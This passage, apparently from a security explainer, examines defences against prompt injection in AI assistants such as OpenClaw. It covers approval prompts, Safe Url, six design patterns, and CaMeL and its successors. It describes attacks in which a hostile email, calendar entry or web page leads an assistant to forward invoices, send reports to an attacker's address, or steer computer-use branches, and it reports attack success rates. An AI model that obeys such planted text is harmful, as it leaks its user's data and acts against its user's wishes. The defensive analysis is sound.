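If no rule can settle whether an action is acceptable, the program can ask the user to confirm it. Confirmation can stop any action, including one that nobody thought to forbid. It takes little effort if the user has just asked for an email and can glance at the draft before it is sent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that confirmation is much harder through a voice interface.

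The protection is only as good as the user's judgement. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, even a vigilant user might miss data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't display. Shell commands are even harder to check, because most people can't read them and an attacker can choose ones that look innocent. Exempting actions that seem safe from approval, such as email to colleagues, doesn't work well either, because a misled assistant could email a coworker in the user's name and ask them to approve something dangerous.

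Frequent requests make careless approval more likely. OpenClaw's timer starts 48 runs a day by default. If each run produced one approval request, the parent would see about 17,500 a year, nearly all of them harmless. Willison describes users who end up saying yes to everything, and notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show how often people approve harmful tool calls, but noticing one bad request among thousands is a lot to expect of a person.

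OpenClaw can save the user's attention by asking for approval less often, and its page on *Exec approvals* describes several ways to do this. It can run listed commands without asking, and the user can add a command to the list by choosing to always allow it. In another mode, an automatic reviewer looks at unlisted commands before any of them reach a person.

Once the user has approved a command, OpenClaw won't run an altered version of it. It also tries to identify the file the command will use, and refuses to run the command if that file has changed since the approval. If it can't reach anyone to ask for approval, it refuses by default. But these approvals cover only commands on a real machine, so they don't apply to other actions, such as sending a message with the messaging tool.

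### Control of outgoing data

OpenAI pairs its customer service comparison with source-sink analysis, a method from ordinary security engineering. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page that the assistant reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. An attack needs both, so a developer who controls the sinks doesn't have to recognise every attack at the source. The lethal trifecta is similar, but a sink can be any dangerous capability, not only one that sends data out.

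Safe Url checks one kind of sink. It looks for information that the assistant learned in the conversation and is about to send to a third party, for example in the address of a link. When it finds some, it either shows the information to the user and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the assistant to try another way. OpenAI also applies the check to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches in its Deep Research tool.

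This is a much better question for a user than whether to run a shell command, because the user can see exactly what data would be sent. But Safe Url has to detect the leak first, and OpenAI's post doesn't give a figure for how often it misses one. Safe Url also can't prevent a misled assistant from deleting mail, because deletion doesn't send any data.

### Six ways to keep untrusted text away from decisions

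Under all these limits, the model still reads everything and chooses every action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose dividing the work so that untrusted text can't trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six design patterns and apply them to ten kinds of assistant. "LLM" in one of the pattern names stands for large language model.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the user gives up |
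|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results | Any task outside the fixed set |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any outside text | Change what goes into those actions, such as the wording of an email | Changing the plan in response to the results |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Tasks that don't divide up this way |
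| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing outside text, while a second reads that text but has no tools | Falsify what the second model returns | Tasks that the first model can't plan blind |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Falsify the values that the program uses | Tasks whose steps nobody can write in advance |
| Context-minimisation | The program removes the user's words from the context before the model writes its answer | Influence the query, but not the wording of the answer | Answers that depend on the user's exact words |

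Context-minimisation protects against a somewhat different danger from the rest, namely hostile text in the user's own request, such as text copied from a malicious website.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the user's boss. With plan-then-execute, the model commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. A hostile calendar entry can change the text of the email but can't change the recipient or add another step. In another example, an assistant collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, so a hostile file can at most cause itself to be counted as an invoice.

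Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant loses little by fixing its plan in advance, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what other people write. This seems right for most requests, though not for "do what my accountant's email asks". A fixed plan also gives less protection in one of the researchers' own examples, where the assistant replies to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The steps can be fixed (read the email, search the mailbox, write the reply), but the email still determines what the assistant searches for. The researchers acknowledge that hostile text could get the assistant to look up something sensitive and hide it in the reply.

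"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" also argues that a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. OpenClaw is about as general-purpose as an assistant can be, so the patterns suit particular jobs that people give it better than they suit the whole program.

### "Send the report to the address in Anna's email"

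*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) presents CaMeL, the most complete attempt to enforce the line between data and code outside the model. CaMeL develops an idea from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) and is an example of the code-then-execute pattern.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in Anna's email. An attacker has taken over Anna's account and written the email. It gives a false address for the report and contains an instruction to forward last month's invoices.

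In an ordinary assistant, the model reads the email along with the user's request before it chooses its next tool call. It might send the report to the false address, forward the invoices, or both, and nothing outside the model prevents this.

CaMeL begins with a privileged model, which sees the user's request but not the email. From the request alone, it writes a short program with these steps:

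1. Find Anna's latest email.
2. Extract an email address from it.
3. Find the report.
4. Send the report to that address.

Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program. For the second step, it gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return text formatted as an email address. The interpreter stores the answer under a name. The privileged model can use that name in its program but never receives the answer.

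The instruction to forward the invoices now has no effect. Even if it completely misleads the quarantined model, that model can return only an address, and the program has no step for forwarding invoices. The attacker can't get around this by rewording the email, just as nobody can turn a surname into a command in a parameterised query. CaMeL enforces a line between data and code in the assistant as a whole, although neither of its models has such a line internally.

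The false address is a different problem, because the program needs an address from the email and the attacker has supplied one. Even if the quarantined model works perfectly, Willison's original design would send the report to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this as the design's main weakness.

CaMeL therefore labels every value. The labels are a form of capability, the idea behind the repair to Hardy's compiler. They record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The address carries a label showing that it came from the email, and so does anything the program derives from it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a formal model of this kind of tracking in which changing untrusted data can't affect any value that the program recognises as trusted. An address taken from an email stays untrusted, and a planted instruction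 can't alter the subject or body of the message.

Before the interpreter sends the report, it checks a policy. Willison works through a very similar request in which the policy allows email only to a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already cover the address, the interpreter sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

The user now has to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar address from Anna's email. The user would see the same question if Anna had really changed her address, because CaMeL tracks where the address came from but can't establish whether it is correct. The user could telephone Anna to check. If the user simply approves the request, the report goes to the attacker even though CaMeL has worked as intended.

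A policy on who may read each document helps if the attacker gives the address of someone the user knows but who shouldn't see the report. That address might pass a check on recipients, but it would fail a check against the report's permitted readers, provided someone had recorded them.

| What the hostile email contains | Ordinary assistant | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with a policy on recipients |
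|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the invoices | Depends on the model | Blocked | Blocked |
| A false address the user has never used | Depends on the model | Report goes to the attacker | User has to approve the address |
| The address of an acquaintance who shouldn't see the report | Depends on the model | Report goes to the acquaintance | Report goes out, unless a policy also checks who may read it |

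CaMeL can also improve privacy. As Willison notes, the privileged model never receives the user's mail, so the company that runs it doesn't either. Extracting an address is fairly easy, so the quarantined model can be a small one that runs on the user's own computer.

### What CaMeL costs

The privileged model has to plan without seeing anything the tools return. If Anna's email lists two addresses, or asks for a different version of the report, the program can't adapt unless the plan already allows for it. Developers must also describe the form of every tool's output in advance.

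In October, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reported how CaMeL affects task completion in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. Every agent used CaMeL without any policies. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. The effect on an assistant working alone might be larger or smaller.

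Attacks were measured in a separate test, which used a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded only 1.5% of the time, and all 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 failed.

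On these figures alone, an owner with one of the newest models would give up a good deal of usefulness for very little extra safety by adopting CaMeL. But the attacks came from a benchmark, and nobody had adapted them to these models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score doesn't show that it would resist stronger attacks. Trained resistance is weakest against an attacker who can practise, but once CaMeL has set a program's steps, an attacker can't add one, however much they practise. The case for CaMeL is therefore strongest where the data is valuable enough to attract a patient attacker.

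The usefulness figures don't include the burden of policies, because the researchers used none. An owner who wanted protection against the false address would have to write rules and answer questions. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add to the prompt.

### Later work on CaMeL

The few attacks that still succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests had the same cause. One agent read a web page or another outside source and put some of the text into its instructions to a second agent, whose privileged model then treated that text as though its user had written it. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the system as a whole no longer tracked which text came from outside.

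The proposed solution gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing material from a tool. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded. Performance on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. The reader agent that OpenClaw recommends has the same weakness if it passes its summary to the main agent as text.

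CaMeLoT, the system from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks every path through the program before any of it runs. In one of their examples, a company's policy forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. CaMeL would check this only when the program reached that step, perhaps after a long analysis. If CaMeLoT finds a path that breaks a policy, it returns that path to the privileged model, which can try to write a better program.

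This early check happens before the address is available, so it can only take into account that the address will come from Anna's email. A policy against sending mail to untrusted addresses would therefore reject the plan even if Anna's email contained an address the user already trusted. CaMeL can make that distinction while the program is running. CaMeLoT can also reject safe programs because it simplifies loops.

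Planning in advance is especially awkward for an assistant that operates a computer screen, because it normally looks at the screen before deciding where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the privileged model writes a complete plan with branches for what might appear. A hostile web page can't add a branch, but it may mislead the assistant into taking the wrong one, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. The system runs redundant checks on what the assistant observes and stops if they indicate an attack.

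### What OpenClaw offers now

OpenClaw has some form of most of the simpler limits, but owners have to switch on or set up nearly all of them.

| Limit | What OpenClaw offers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A sandbox for tools | Off |
| Reduced privilege | Separate agents with fewer tools | Owner has to set them up |
| Written rules | Lists of permitted commands, and tool restrictions for each agent | All commands allowed on the owner's machine |
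| Confirmation | User approval for commands | Off |
| Control of outgoing data | No network inside the standard sandbox, and optional limits on messaging | Sandbox off, and an agent with the messaging tool can write to other conversations and services |

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls running commands without approval "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate choice about the user experience. An older OpenClaw guide includes a stricter configuration that owners can copy. It turns off shell commands, file tools and automation, leaving the assistant able mainly to exchange messages. The owner can then restore tools one at a time for agents that need them. This is a sensible way to start, but many owners installed OpenClaw for the tools this configuration removes.

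OpenClaw's developers say owners who keep the defaults are "in good shape", but Li and colleagues call OpenClaw and similar agents "insecure by default" because they combine untrusted input, autonomy, extensions and privileged access. Li and colleagues are closer to the truth for an assistant that reads its owner's mail, since the defaults mainly restrict who can message it.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw closes only part of this gap. NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* explains that NemoClaw restricts network and file access but leaves OpenClaw to detect prompt injection by looking for common attack phrases. David C warns against relying on such filters. OpenClaw's own advice is to use tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxing wherever the possible damage would be unacceptable.

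The developers also acknowledge what these controls can't do. The older guide says there is no "perfectly secure" setup, and the page on sandboxing says the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary". Command approvals don't account for every way one program can load another. The developers don't promise that OpenClaw will protect people who share an assistant from one another, since anybody who can message it can use all its tools. Owners who need that protection have to run a separate gateway for each person, ideally on separate machines.
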